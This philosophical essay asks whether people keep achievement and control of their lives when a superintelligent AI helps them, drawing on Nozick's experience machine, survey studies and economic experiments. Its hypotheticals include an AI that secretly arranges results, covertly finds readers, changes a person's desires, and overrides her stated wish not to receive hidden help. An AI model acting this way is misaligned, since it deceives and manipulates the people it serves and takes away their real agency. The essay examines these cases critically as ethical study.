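The teacher seems the least troubling of these helpers. It finishes its work before the novelist starts hers, and it succeeds only if she can then do without it. The effort account still implies a loss if she now writes easily what she would once have struggled with. But people who learn to do something easily tend to go on to something harder, and the well-taught novelist can attempt a book with six narrators. Karlan makes this point about AI tutors, arguing that unless human beings are already near the limit of what they can do, the best of them will surpass the old standards.

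An editor works on the book itself, so credit for it is harder to divide. Sosa argues that when a quarterback throws a touchdown pass, his competence is only part of the whole team's competence, which explains the touchdown more fully. Likewise, if the novelist wrote a strong book with a slow opening and the AI noticed that it should start at chapter four, the finished opening shows the skill of both. No sharp line separates this from a book that the AI has rewritten sentence by sentence, but if her contribution to its quality keeps shrinking, at some point the book is no longer mainly hers. Deciding which changes to accept is also a contribution, though a smaller one if she accepts them all because the AI is always right.

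The accounts disagree most about cases where the AI removes an obstacle. Sosa distinguishes a person's skill from her condition and her situation. A good driver still has her skill when she is drunk or on ice, though she can't use it well. A second job that leaves the novelist exhausted also keeps her from using her skill well, and removing that job adds none of the AI's skill to the book. Hirji would go further, because the hardship was extrinsic to writing, and without it the novelist may fully use her creative abilities for the first time. This seems more plausible than Bradford's verdict that the book is now less of an achievement, though some writers would regret having had it easier. A person may be proud of having written a novel while working night shifts, and if the AI removes the night shifts, it also removes the chance of that achievement.

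An AI might also give her the skill directly, by altering her brain overnight, which would make her rather like Karlan's violinist. Sosa's test seems to count the book as hers, since the skill is in her and explains the success. Pritchard requires more, at least for knowledge. An ability must be reliable and also suitably integrated with the person's other dispositions. He gives the example of Alvin, whose brain lesion makes him believe, correctly, that he has a brain lesion. The process that produces this belief fails Pritchard's requirement. If the novelist woke up producing perfect chapters that she couldn't revise or connect with anything she cared about, she would be much like Alvin, but probably not after she had used the implanted skill in her own way for ten years.

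### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that automation already threatens achievement at work. Other philosophers had worried about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and no person seems to blame. An achievement gap is the positive counterpart, in which something good comes about at work but the people there have less claim to credit for it than they would have had before automation.

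On one account, an achievement is judged by four variables: the value of the output, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much effort and sacrifice she put into it, and whether she acted voluntarily. No single variable is decisive. A lottery winner owes the result to luck, whereas Bill Gates was lucky to come of age when personal computers did but also wrote important software and managed a successful business. Effort and sacrifice include years of training as well as exertion on the day, so a professional runner can achieve more than a struggling amateur. Someone forced at gunpoint to run a marathon would still have achieved something by finishing it.

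Automation tends to weaken the first three variables. If machines take over a person's whole job, she can no longer achieve anything in it. If she works alongside them, she may follow a machine's instructions, as an Amazon warehouse worker does when an algorithm plans the route for each round of picking. She may maintain the machine, which Danaher and Nyholm compare to working in a touring musician's road crew. The crew's work is necessary, but the valuable thing is the music. Or she may supervise, which leaves her more of the creative work, though few people get such jobs. Even supervisors can lose some of their claim to the result. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, found its own strategies, so its designers can't claim its winning moves as theirs.

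The novelist could work with an AI in any of these ways. She counts as a supervisor if she plans the story and the AI writes the sentences, but as following orders if the AI plans and she writes, however beautiful her sentences are. This is a weakness in the classification, because in fiction the sentences may be the greater part of the achievement. *Hamlet*, for example, has a stock revenge plot, and turning that plot into the play was at least as valuable as devising it.

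Danaher and Nyholm anticipate the objection that technology adds new burdens as it removes old ones. Uber drivers no longer have to look for passengers or plan routes, but they have to work long hours to earn a decent wage and put effort into their ratings. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra burdens don't increase an achievement if they are arbitrary or come from less valuable work. This seems right, and it is also a reason not to measure achievement by effort alone.

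The replies mostly accept the worry but dispute its size. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* agrees that automation threatens meaningful work, but objects that the claim about "gaps" rests on several conceptual ambiguities. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2025) distinguishes the weak claim that automation may cause some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may leave people with fewer chances of achievement at work overall. The article argues against the strong claim by describing situations in which automation makes work more meaningful.

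For present-day work, the weak claim is better supported. Danaher and Nyholm's examples show how a gap can open, but nobody has counted how many jobs lose more than they gain. A superintelligence makes the strong claim more plausible. People whose work a machine takes over can move on to something more valuable only while there is valuable work that machines don't do better, and by hypothesis a superintelligence does nearly all of it better.

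The credit might instead go to the machine. Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* that AlphaGo's victory had the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that the achievement was AlphaGo's own. Karlan doubts it, because Go isn't difficult for AlphaGo in any obvious sense and the program probably doesn't have the beliefs that competent causation requires. Both were writing about a Go program, and a superintelligence might meet the conditions much more easily. If it did, the result would be the superintelligence's achievement rather than that of the person who had hoped to achieve it.

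Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects, but add that automation could create achievement gaps there too. The novelist faces such a gap if the AI can write better novels than she can, even if it never writes one.

### When the AI could do better but stands aside

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Eight years after his match against AlphaGo, The Decoder reported that he was still deeply impressed by it and feared that AI could change values such as creativity and originality.

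One thing Lee might have lost is the distinction of being the best of all at Go, which Karlan thinks is real but worth little. If the universe contained only five untalented Go players, one of them would be the best, and it would hardly matter. When two great players meet and one always wins narrowly, nearly all the value is in the games they play. Nobody thinks less of sprinters because a fighter jet can cover 400 metres faster.

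One objection is that thinking, not running, made human beings special. Karlan answers that perfectionists value capacities that are characteristic of human beings, whether or not anything else has them. If we met aliens who reasoned as we do, human reasoning would be worth as much as before. This is a good answer about value, but it may not help Lee. Someone who has devoted his life to being the best at something can be sad that this is no longer possible without misjudging the value of his games.

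IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and chess programs have since become too strong for any human to compete with. Yet Karlan reports that chess had never been more popular, judging by registrations on the largest chess website in 2020, and that grandmasters still play one another for large prizes. Players have also learned new openings from the programs and taken up faster forms of the game. The 2020 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because that was also the year of the lockdowns and of a hit television series about chess. But people have gone on playing seriously for more than two decades, which refutes the idea that nobody will bother with a skill once a machine is better at it.

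In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits explains why people choose a harder way of doing something when an easier one exists. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could get it there fastest by carrying it. The rules forbid this, and she accepts them because otherwise there would be no golf. Similarly, a chess player could get better moves from a chess engine on a phone, so tournaments ban phones. The engine is one more efficient means that the players agree to do without. Seen this way, better methods have never threatened games, because playing a game requires giving up a more efficient method.

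Suits extends this to a utopia in which machines supply everything. A bored man, John Striver, decides to build a house, although he could have one instantly by thinking of it. Suits concludes that Striver's carpentry is now a game. The novelist would be in the same position if she wrote her own book when the AI could give her a better one to put her name to. Her book could still be an achievement by the tests of Bradford, Hirji and Sosa, because writing it would be hard and her skill would explain the result.

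For a book to be a writer's own achievement, the AI has to leave the writing to her. If it slips her a better ending in a dream, she has had the same kind of help as a chess player with a hidden phone. An AI that only stands ready to finish the book if she gives up doesn't make the pages she wrote any less hers. But she would need some reason to trust that it hadn't secretly helped, as chess players need to trust that their opponents aren't cheating.

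### Doing something hard and being needed

Striver's life may still lack something, because nobody needs his house. Before the AlphaFold program, working out how a protein folds took great human skill. Karlan points out that a biologist could still learn that skill, and that learning it might be as much of an achievement as ever. But universities paid people for the skill because medicine and biology needed the answers. If the program supplies the answers, the skill becomes something to practise for its own sake.

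Being needed and achieving something can occur separately. If a hospital has only one possible donor with a rare blood type, it needs him badly, but lying still for ten minutes is no achievement. A grandmaster who wins a brilliant game has achieved a great deal, even though nobody would have been harmed if she had stayed at home. A person is needed only if something worthwhile will be lost unless she acts, but all she needs to do something hard is a task that tests her.

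Many people want both from the same activity. Danaher and Nyholm come close to this point when they suggest that a worker in a minor role could take pride in what the whole team produces, but only if her own task feels somehow essential to it. The feeling isn't quite enough, since a manager could produce it by flattery. If the team would do just as well without her, she isn't needed, even if she feels she is.

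Suits also saw this problem. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia who decide that life is hardly worth living if it is only a game. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they outlaw the machines. They have as many hard things to do as they like, but they miss being needed.

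Nick Bostrom takes up the same problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" where technology has made human effort unnecessary for practical purposes. He thinks this would affect leisure as well as work, since a person would have no practical reason to exercise if a pill kept her just as fit. People could give themselves artificial purposes, as they do when they play a game. Bostrom also looks for purposes that would remain without anyone having to invent them. Some may come from other people's wishes. If a friend wants the novelist to do something by her own efforts, and she wants to please the friend, the AI can't do it for her. Others may come from traditions, or from a duty to honour the dead, which a person might have to carry out herself for it to count.

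These purposes let someone be needed as a particular person rather than as the most capable one. An AI could write the novelist's daughter a better letter, but it would not be from her mother. It is hard to say how much of a life could consist of such purposes. A parent might fill years with them, but a surgeon could not be needed for her surgery in this way, because her patients want to live and most would choose an AI that operates better.

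A benevolent AI can preserve difficult things for people to do much more easily than it can preserve the need for people to do them. It can let a novelist achieve something just by leaving her alone with her book. But she would be needed only if the AI left some good for her to do and did not step in if she failed. It might reasonably do this with a village play, which will not go on unless someone writes it, but it could hardly do so with a vaccine, because people would die unnecessarily if the researchers took an extra year.

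## Do people want to steer their lives or only to believe that they do?

To spare patients the wait for a human team to find a vaccine, an AI could work out the formula itself and arrange a lucky accident in the laboratory that same night, letting the researchers believe they found the vaccine unaided. The patients would live, and the researchers would still feel needed. If the AI hid all its help this well, everyone could feel in control of their lives while controlling very little.

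The novelist might lead either of two lives. In both, 10,000 people read her book, she gets the same letters from them and feels the same pride, and she believes until she dies at ninety that she won her readers by writing well. In the first life she is right, but in the second the AI decided on 10,000 readers before she wrote a word and would have found them for any book, through reviews and recommendations that looked like luck.

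In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky bases his objection to secret help on preferences about external states, which are preferences that something be true, not just that one believe or feel it is. He compares this to a love affair, where someone who wants to love a fellow sentient being doesn't get what he wants from a puppet that feels nothing, even if it fools him completely.

### Toby Ord's question about fun

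The philosopher Toby Ord challenged this in the comments. He asked whether a person could have more fun in one situation than in another if her brain state were identical in both. If Yudkowsky thought so, Ord wrote, he wasn't talking about what most people call fun, which is a property of experiences. If he didn't, Ord asked what a person had less of when certain counterfactuals were true.

In his series on Fun Theory, Yudkowsky uses "Fun" to mean eudaimonia and value. He therefore held that a man in love with a real woman can have more Fun than a man in the same brain state who loves a puppet. He said that his theory was about what *should* be fun, and that anyone who wanted to know which brain states people enjoy should study neurology. He thought a theory that placed all value in such states would imply "simple wireheading", or directly stimulating the brain to produce pleasure.

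Ord said this made more sense, but he found the name strange for a theory in which ordinary fun is not what matters. He also doubted that Yudkowsky meant "should be fun", because Yudkowsky seemed to him to be saying that some conditions are bad for a person even while she is enjoying herself. Yudkowsky insisted on the phrase because he expects that people will one day be able to change what they enjoy and will have to decide what they should enjoy.

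Ord was right about the word "fun". Yudkowsky could say that the two novelists have equal fun and that one still has a better life, without weakening his argument. His remark about wireheading is also too quick, since someone can hold that only experience matters and still prefer the experience of writing a novel to constant pleasure. But Ord's question doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main claim. When another commenter said that a man who knew the woman was virtual would be in a different brain state, someone asked about the man who doesn't know. They cared about bad things happening without their knowledge, and would not have the knowledge erased and "call it a success".

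### What makes a life go well?

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how good a life is for the person living it. They usually sort theories of well-being into three families, which imply different conclusions about the secretly helped novelist.

On a mental-state theory, only experiences make a life better or worse in themselves. On hedonism, the best-known version, only pleasure and pain do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of a Nobel Prize, which on this kind of theory improves the winner's life only through its effects on her experience, such as her pleasure in it. The novelist has the same experiences in both lives, so the theory implies that both are equally good for her. A mental-state theorist could still warn the AI that the novelist might find out and be miserable, but a superintelligence could make that risk very small.

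On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes better the more the person gets what she wants. The secretly helped novelist wanted 10,000 readers and has them. If she also wanted her writing to be the reason, she lacks something, whether or not she ever finds out. If all she wanted was to feel successful, she lacks nothing. (There is a subjective version of this theory, on which it is enough to *believe* that one is getting what one wants. It belongs with the mental-state theories.)

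On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement, autonomy and often pleasure. The secretly helped novelist may have plenty of friendship and pleasure, but she is wrong about a central fact of her life, and on most lists that would make her life worse. How much worse depends on which items are listed and how much each counts, and philosophers who favour such lists disagree about both.

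### Nozick's experience machine

The most famous argument against mental-state theories uses a far more thorough deception. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would think and feel that she was writing a great novel. She would choose her experiences in advance and then forget that she was in the tank. In his 1989 version, she plugs in for life, and the machine can add random events to surprise her. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

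One can set out the argument like this:

1. If only experience made a life good for the person living it, no life outside the machine would be better for her than the best life inside it.
2. Some lives outside the machine would be better for her than the best life inside it.
3. Therefore, something besides experience makes a life good for the person living it.

The first premise is fairly safe, because the machine can supply any experience that a life outside could. Nozick supports the second by asking readers whether they would plug in for life. He expects them to refuse, and thinks their refusal would show them that something besides experience matters to them.

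Even if nearly everyone would refuse a lifetime of bliss in order to stay in touch with reality, it doesn't strictly follow that contact with reality is good for people. Most people value wealth, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but this doesn't show that anyone who doesn't value it is making a mistake. The argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. Perhaps people would refuse because contact with reality is good for them. A critic can then weaken the argument by finding a better explanation.

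Nozick suggested that people would refuse to enter the experience machine because they want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made world. None of these reasons clearly applies to the secretly helped novelist. She really wrote a book, and real people read it. She lacks only the connection she believes in between how well she wrote and how many people read her.

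Another of Nozick's machines, the "result machine", is closer to her case. It produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. The results are real, so anyone who still objects to the machine wants more than contact with reality and a changed world. Nozick found such machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. In 1989 he added that people want actual, free choice, "not merely the appearance of that".

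### Asking people whether they would plug in

For decades, philosophers mostly relied on their own reactions to the machine and their students'. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard instead gave participants a story, which Ross (2022) quotes in a student essay, *A Response to The Experience Machine*. A Mr Smith rings the doorbell on a Saturday morning and explains that, through a terrible mistake, the participant has spent her whole life in an experience machine meant for somebody else. She can go back to her real life, or stay connected and forget the conversation.

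Among participants who were told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave the machine. Only 50% left among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 13% left among those told that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% figure, which makes people seem far more attached to the machine than they were. In a follow-up, De Brigard told people that their real lives were "not at all like" the ones they had known, and 59% stayed in the machine.

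De Brigard explained these answers by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People want to stay where they are, whether inside the machine or outside it, so perhaps neither group cares much about reality as such. But each of the first three groups had only 24 students, so one answer changed a group's result by about four percentage points. And about half of the first two groups were willing to leave the only life they had known for a real one, which is hard to explain if reality means nothing to them.

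The people who stayed may also have had good reasons. According to *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019), Basil Smith argued that they were trying to keep particular things of value, such as the people and places they knew, and that this is perfectly rational.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) sought a version of the thought experiment in which neither option was the status quo. His participants were first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand. Of the 79 given Nozick's original scenario, 84% refused to plug in. In Weijers's scenario, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember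 choosing. Asked what would be best for Boris himself, about 55% of 77 students picked the machine.

The status quo accounts for only part of the change. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) broke the 40-point rise in support for the machine into three steps. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story added 16 points, having students choose for a stranger added 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly added 12.

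Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris would also have a much more enjoyable life in the machine. Someone could think that reality is good for him and still recommend the machine because they think the extra pleasure is worth more. So Rowland rewrote the story to make both lives equally enjoyable and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

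Critics call this the freebie problem. Someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life if she loses no pleasure by it, in case she is wrong. Rowland also didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 said they would have wanted to. These are fair objections if the aim is to measure how much people value reality. But the novelist's two lives also feel the same, so Rowland's comparison is the right one for her. It suggests that most people would choose the honest life for her if she lost nothing by it.

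Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with an experience pill, which makes people feel wonderful while they go on perceiving the world as it is. In their study, 29% of people were willing to use the machine and 53% were willing to take the pill. Much of the resistance to the machine may therefore come from not wanting to lose contact with the real world, which the secretly helped novelist keeps.

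Whether people would enter an experience machine also depends heavily on what their family and friends do. In unpublished surveys, Weijers asked American participants whether they would accept a permanent place in a machine in the year 2062. Many more accepted when told that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, even though they would meet only simulated versions of their families inside.

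| Survey | What people were choosing | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Whether to enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Whether to stay in the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Whether to stay, with a rich life in Monaco outside | 50% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Whether to stay, with a prison cell outside | 87% |
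| Weijers, 77 students | Boris's future, with more pleasure in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland, 81 people | Boris's future, with equal pleasure either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to use a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to take a pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 140 people | Whether to enter a machine in 2062 | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 people | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 68% |

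All these machines take away much more than a person's power to steer her life. A change in Weijers's wording comes closest to testing that power alone. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and about 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. In the later version people only *felt* as if they made such decisions, and 55% chose it, as the table shows. Samples of this size could easily differ by that much through chance, and the two groups answered in different years. Students may also have missed a few altered words in a long story. Still, if they had cared a great deal about making real decisions rather than just feeling that they did, the drop would probably have been larger.

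### Bias and useful habits

Mental-state theorists can use these results to explain in another way why people refuse the machine. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a study of electricity customers, some with a reliable and expensive supply and others with a cheaper, less reliable one. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination marked as their current one, and only 6% wanted the other group's. If people are this attached to their current electricity plan, they may well refuse the machine because they are attached to their current life.

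To detect this bias, one can reverse the choice and see whether people's preference reverses too. Weijers takes this test from a 2006 paper by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. De Brigard's doorbell story reverses the choice in this way.

People also have trouble accepting the story as told. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Guido Löhr (2018) found such failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. Others refuse on moral grounds, such as not wanting to abandon a partner or a child, which have no bearing on what would be best for them.

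Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists have used such findings to deny that there is a widespread intuition against hedonism. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) maintains his earlier view, adds risk aversion to the possible explanations, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

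These explanations work well against Nozick's original case but less well against the novelist's. In her case, nobody has to enter a tank or trust a strange device, and no child goes without a parent. Status quo bias can't explain Rowland's result, since Boris has spent half his life on each side. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that in comparisons like Rowland's, people prefer the real life because it contributes more to the world, which would make it morally better but not better for the person. That explanation doesn't fit the novelist's case, because she gives 10,000 people the same book in both of her lives.

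A mental-state theorist can also reply that perhaps people care about reality because caring about it has usually been useful. A novelist who wants to know whether her revisions really work will learn more than one who is content to feel that they do. After thirty years she may want the truth for its own sake, much as a miser comes to want money he will never spend. But if an AI secures her results anyway, wanting the truth may no longer do her any good.

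One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave a similar evolutionary explanation. Nearly everyone who could steer our ancestors was selfish, so people who didn't resist would have ended up working for someone else's benefit. If the dislike of being steered evolved to protect people from exploiters, it may serve no purpose against a benevolent AI.

I find both stories about where the preference came from plausible, but neither shows that people are wrong to have it. People probably enjoy food because enjoying it helped their ancestors survive, and hedonists don't conclude that the enjoyment is worthless. Hedonists can answer that pleasure is obviously good to anyone who feels it, whereas nobody can feel the difference between steering and seeming to steer. This is a serious reply to someone like Nozick, who treats people's reactions as evidence that contact with reality is good. It is much weaker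 against a desire theorist, who needs only the fact that the novelist wants to steer, however she came to want it.

### The stranger on the train

A different problem for desire theorists is that people want so many things. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines talking to a stranger on a train. She tells him about her ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. They never meet again, and years later she succeeds without his ever hearing of it. If a person's life goes better whenever something he wanted comes about, her success has made Parfit's life better, which is hard to believe.

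If the stranger's success doesn't benefit Parfit, the novelist's unseen loss may not harm her. Desire theorists therefore need to limit which desires count toward a person's well-being, in a way that excludes Parfit's desire for the stranger's success but still includes the novelist's preference.

Parfit considers counting only a person's desires about his own life. This excludes his desire for the stranger's success, while the novelist's wish to have won her own readers plainly concerns her life. Mark Overvold proposed a stricter test that counts only desires for things that could not be so unless the person existed. The stranger could have succeeded if Parfit had never been born, but the novelist's choices can't make a difference unless she exists. Her preference easily passes both tests, but they are harder to apply in other cases. A father who wants his daughter to be happy may also want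 to have been a good father to her, and it is unclear how much of her happiness then counts as part of his own life.

Another possible limit is awareness. On this view, getting what one wants is good for a person only if she knows about it. Parfit never learns of the stranger's success, so it does him no good. This limit doesn't help the AI's case, even though the novelist never learns of the AI's help. She believes that she won her readers, but the belief is false, so she doesn't *know* that she has what she wanted and doesn't benefit. The limit would help the AI's case only if it applied to harms too. The novelist would then have missed a good without being harmed, but she would still be worse off than the novelist who really won her readers.

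### Wanting one's choices to make the difference

Someone who wants her choices to determine what happens has a preference about the world outside her mind. The novelist, for example, has the same beliefs and feelings in both lives, but her preference is satisfied in only one. An AI can therefore make her feel fully in control without satisfying that preference.

Her preference is also stranger than most because it is about something that never happened. Someone who wants a faithful husband wants him to behave in a certain way, whereas the novelist wants it to be true that fewer people would have read her book if it had been worse. Even an unused guarantee would therefore leave her preference unsatisfied, although all her readers came unprompted.

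Some people who would hate to be in love with a puppet will find it hard to care about this, but preferences about what would have happened are common. Most people want friends who would stand by them in trouble, and a woman whose friends would all have deserted her lacks something she wanted even if she never gets into trouble. The comparison is imperfect, because her friends' disloyalty reflects how they feel about her now, whereas the AI with the guarantee wishes the novelist only good. Still, it shows that a preference can be reasonable even if no actual event will ever satisfy or frustrate it.

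She may never have had to decide whether she wants this dependence or only the credit for her readers. Secretly recruiting readers for her would take away that credit, but a guarantee of readers that was never used would not.

### Does it matter how many people want it?

Nobody seems to have surveyed a large group of people about an AI that helps in secret and leaves everything else real. If somebody did, and 90% said they wanted their choices to make the difference, would it then be good for the novelist that her choices did?

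On a mental-state theory, the survey would matter only because the AI would learn from it how many people to keep unaware of its help. On a desire theory, only the novelist's own wants matter, so the secret help harms her in some way only if she is among the 90%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the awkward consequence that, on a desire theory, the people who do want to enter the experience machine would be better off inside, although most people think that a life in the machine is not a good one. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) likewise questions the usual view that the machine is a problem only for hedonists.

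On an objective-list theory, the number of people who want something is at best evidence that it is good. Nozick says explicitly that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. If he is right, the 10% are missing something too. A survey could support that view only if nothing else explained the answers better, and people's answers on this subject aren't very consistent. Weijers remarks that people often say confidently that an event they never experience can, or can't, make their lives worse, and then contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs.

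A desire theory seems to me the best fit for a preference like the novelist's. Some people care a great deal about having steered their own careers and others only want the career, and it would be odd to tell the second group that they have lost something important. But the theory is vulnerable to an AI that can change what people want. Instead of letting the novelist win her own readers, the AI could make her stop caring how she got them. If only her present desires count, she would then have everything she wanted. To avoid this conclusion, a desire theorist has to give some weight to what she wanted before the AI changed her, or to what she would have wanted if it had left her alone. It is hard to say how much weight, because people sometimes outgrow their old ambitions, and nobody thinks they must go on satisfying them.

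Before she starts the book, the AI could ask her, without revealing any plans, whether she would want help she never found out about if she were going to fail. It could make this one of a hundred questions about her wishes. Some people would say yes, and for them the deception would be something like a surprise party. If she says no, an AI designed by a hedonist could still calculate that she will be happier with the readers than without them, and find them for her anyway. It would be acting benevolently by its designer's definition, and she would never have any reason to complain.

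## What do people give up to keep control, and do they stop trying when help is sure?

People give up nothing by saying they would refuse an experience machine. Economists have tried to measure how much people value control by letting them pay for it, usually with small sums in a laboratory. The main difficulty is that a person who turns down help may think she can do better alone. To show that she values control for its own sake, an experimenter has to know how likely she thinks she is to succeed alone.

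### Three prices for control

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz. Participants looked at questions from their own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated how likely the person assigned each question was to answer it correctly. They learned only afterwards that they would also choose between pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet paid $20 if they answered a certain question correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed their earlier estimates for the two questions and no other information.

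Suppose a woman gives herself a 60% chance and her partner 70%. If she bets on herself, she gives up $2 of expected winnings by her own estimates. She may well be overconfident, but the 60% already includes that. Given their estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

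The working paper, *The Control Premium* (2012), reports somewhat different rates but shows how much people varied. By the stricter of its two methods, 18 of 69 people paid to keep control, six paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither. People paid for control mainly when it lowered their chance of winning only slightly. When the two chances were more than 20 percentage points apart, they nearly always took the better bet.

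Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to make a decision. A principal could run a project herself or hand it to an agent, and whoever ran it chose how much to spend on raising its chance of success. The principal named the lowest spending by the agent at which she would hand over the project. At that level, she was indifferent between a gamble she controlled and one the agent controlled. The experimenters later showed her the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached, and asked what certain sum she would accept in place of each. On average, principals valued the agent's gamble about 17% more, so they had wanted about 17% extra to give up the decision. Overconfidence can't explain this, because both lotteries had stated odds.

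In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), fifty participants in London repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10, and in others the wrong one lost £10. The right shape was random, so nobody could do better than 50%. Participants could then let an algorithmic adviser choose for them, after seeing its success rate and fee. The adviser was the better bet in half the rounds, but people used it in only 29%. When it was the better bet in a round for gains, they kept the choice 47% of the time, and when it was the worse bet, they gave the choice away only 5% of the time.

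In the rounds for gains, choosing for oneself was worth £5 on average, but participants were equally likely to delegate or choose for themselves only when delegating was worth £8.15. The £3.15 difference is the premium for control, and in the rounds for losses the premium was £4.18. Participants overestimated their own accuracy, thinking they picked the right shape 57% of the time. After correcting for this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimated premiums of £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses.

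Distrust may explain some of this premium. People who had searched for a rule through 120 rounds and found none had reason to doubt that an adviser could be right 90% of the time. The experimenters told participants the success rates but did not ask whether they believed the figures. But participants estimated quite accurately how often they had delegated when they should have, which suggests they knew they were losing money.

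The quiz comes closest to what Yudkowsky wants to keep, because the people who bet on themselves tied their pay to their own performance. With the shapes, the result depended on which one a person picked, and people paid for control even though picking took no skill and winning was no achievement.

### Outbidding the preference

On these figures, the average person would let a superintelligence choose the shapes if its help were free and always right. Such an adviser is worth £10 in a round for gains, and the average participant was ready to delegate at £8.15. In a round for losses, delegating to it would lose nothing, and the average participant would have delegated at an expected loss of 82 pence. Individuals varied a lot, so some would probably have kept choosing for themselves.

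It doesn't follow that she would hand over her novel, because choosing shapes isn't part of anyone's life story. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found that the value people place on deciding depends on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether they face gains or losses, so a percentage measured on a £10 prize can't simply be applied to a career. Participants also gave up only one decision at a time and kept the rest. A person might sell any single decision for a small sum and still refuse to sell every decision she will ever make, just as someone who often works late for overtime pay might refuse to sell all her evenings.

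Fear of loss could push people towards delegating. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, found that people were more satisfied with their gains when they had chosen for themselves, but no more satisfied with their losses. This fits badly with the large premium for losses in the shape experiment, although satisfaction and willingness to pay are different measures. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* treats giving up choice for economic security as an ordinary part of social life, since people do it with employers and governments. Someone about to lose her home may be glad to let an AI manage her money.

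Others will accept a better helper if they keep a small part in the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who refused to use an algorithm that forecast far better than they did unless they could slightly change the forecast. A superintelligence could easily meet this condition by letting the novelist adjust its plan for her book by a few per cent, and she might be content. If it foresaw her adjustment and allowed for it beforehand, she would end up with exactly the book it intended.

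### Animals that work for free food

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky repeats, with doubt, a published remark that organisms prefer rewarding themselves to being rewarded by a caretaker. The remark cites the Premack principle, but that principle is not about caretakers. Under the principle, an activity an animal does readily can serve as a reward for one it does less readily, as when a child has to finish her homework before she can play.

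The nearest documented finding is contrafreeloading, working for food when the same food is available free. The psychologist Glen Jensen named it in 1963, after he trained rats to press a bar for food and then put a dish of free food in the cage. Many rats kept pressing for some of their food, and those with more practice pressed more. Later researchers found the same behaviour in pigeons, parrots, monkeys and other species.

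Animals often work for food even when the same food is free, but they do so less when they are very hungry or the work is hard. In a study published in 2021, Mikel Delgado and colleagues gave 17 pet cats a choice between an open tray and a food puzzle, and the cats ate mostly from the tray.

Contrafreeloading is also weak evidence that animals want independence. The experimenter fills both the dish and the dispenser behind the bar, so the rat depends on a caretaker either way. In a 1997 review, Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus explained the behaviour mainly as a way of gathering information. An animal that keeps checking a second source of food will know how to use it if the first runs out. If they are right, the habit is useful because free food is unreliable in nature. An animal whose dish never emptied would gain nothing from checking, though it might keep checking out of instinct or boredom.

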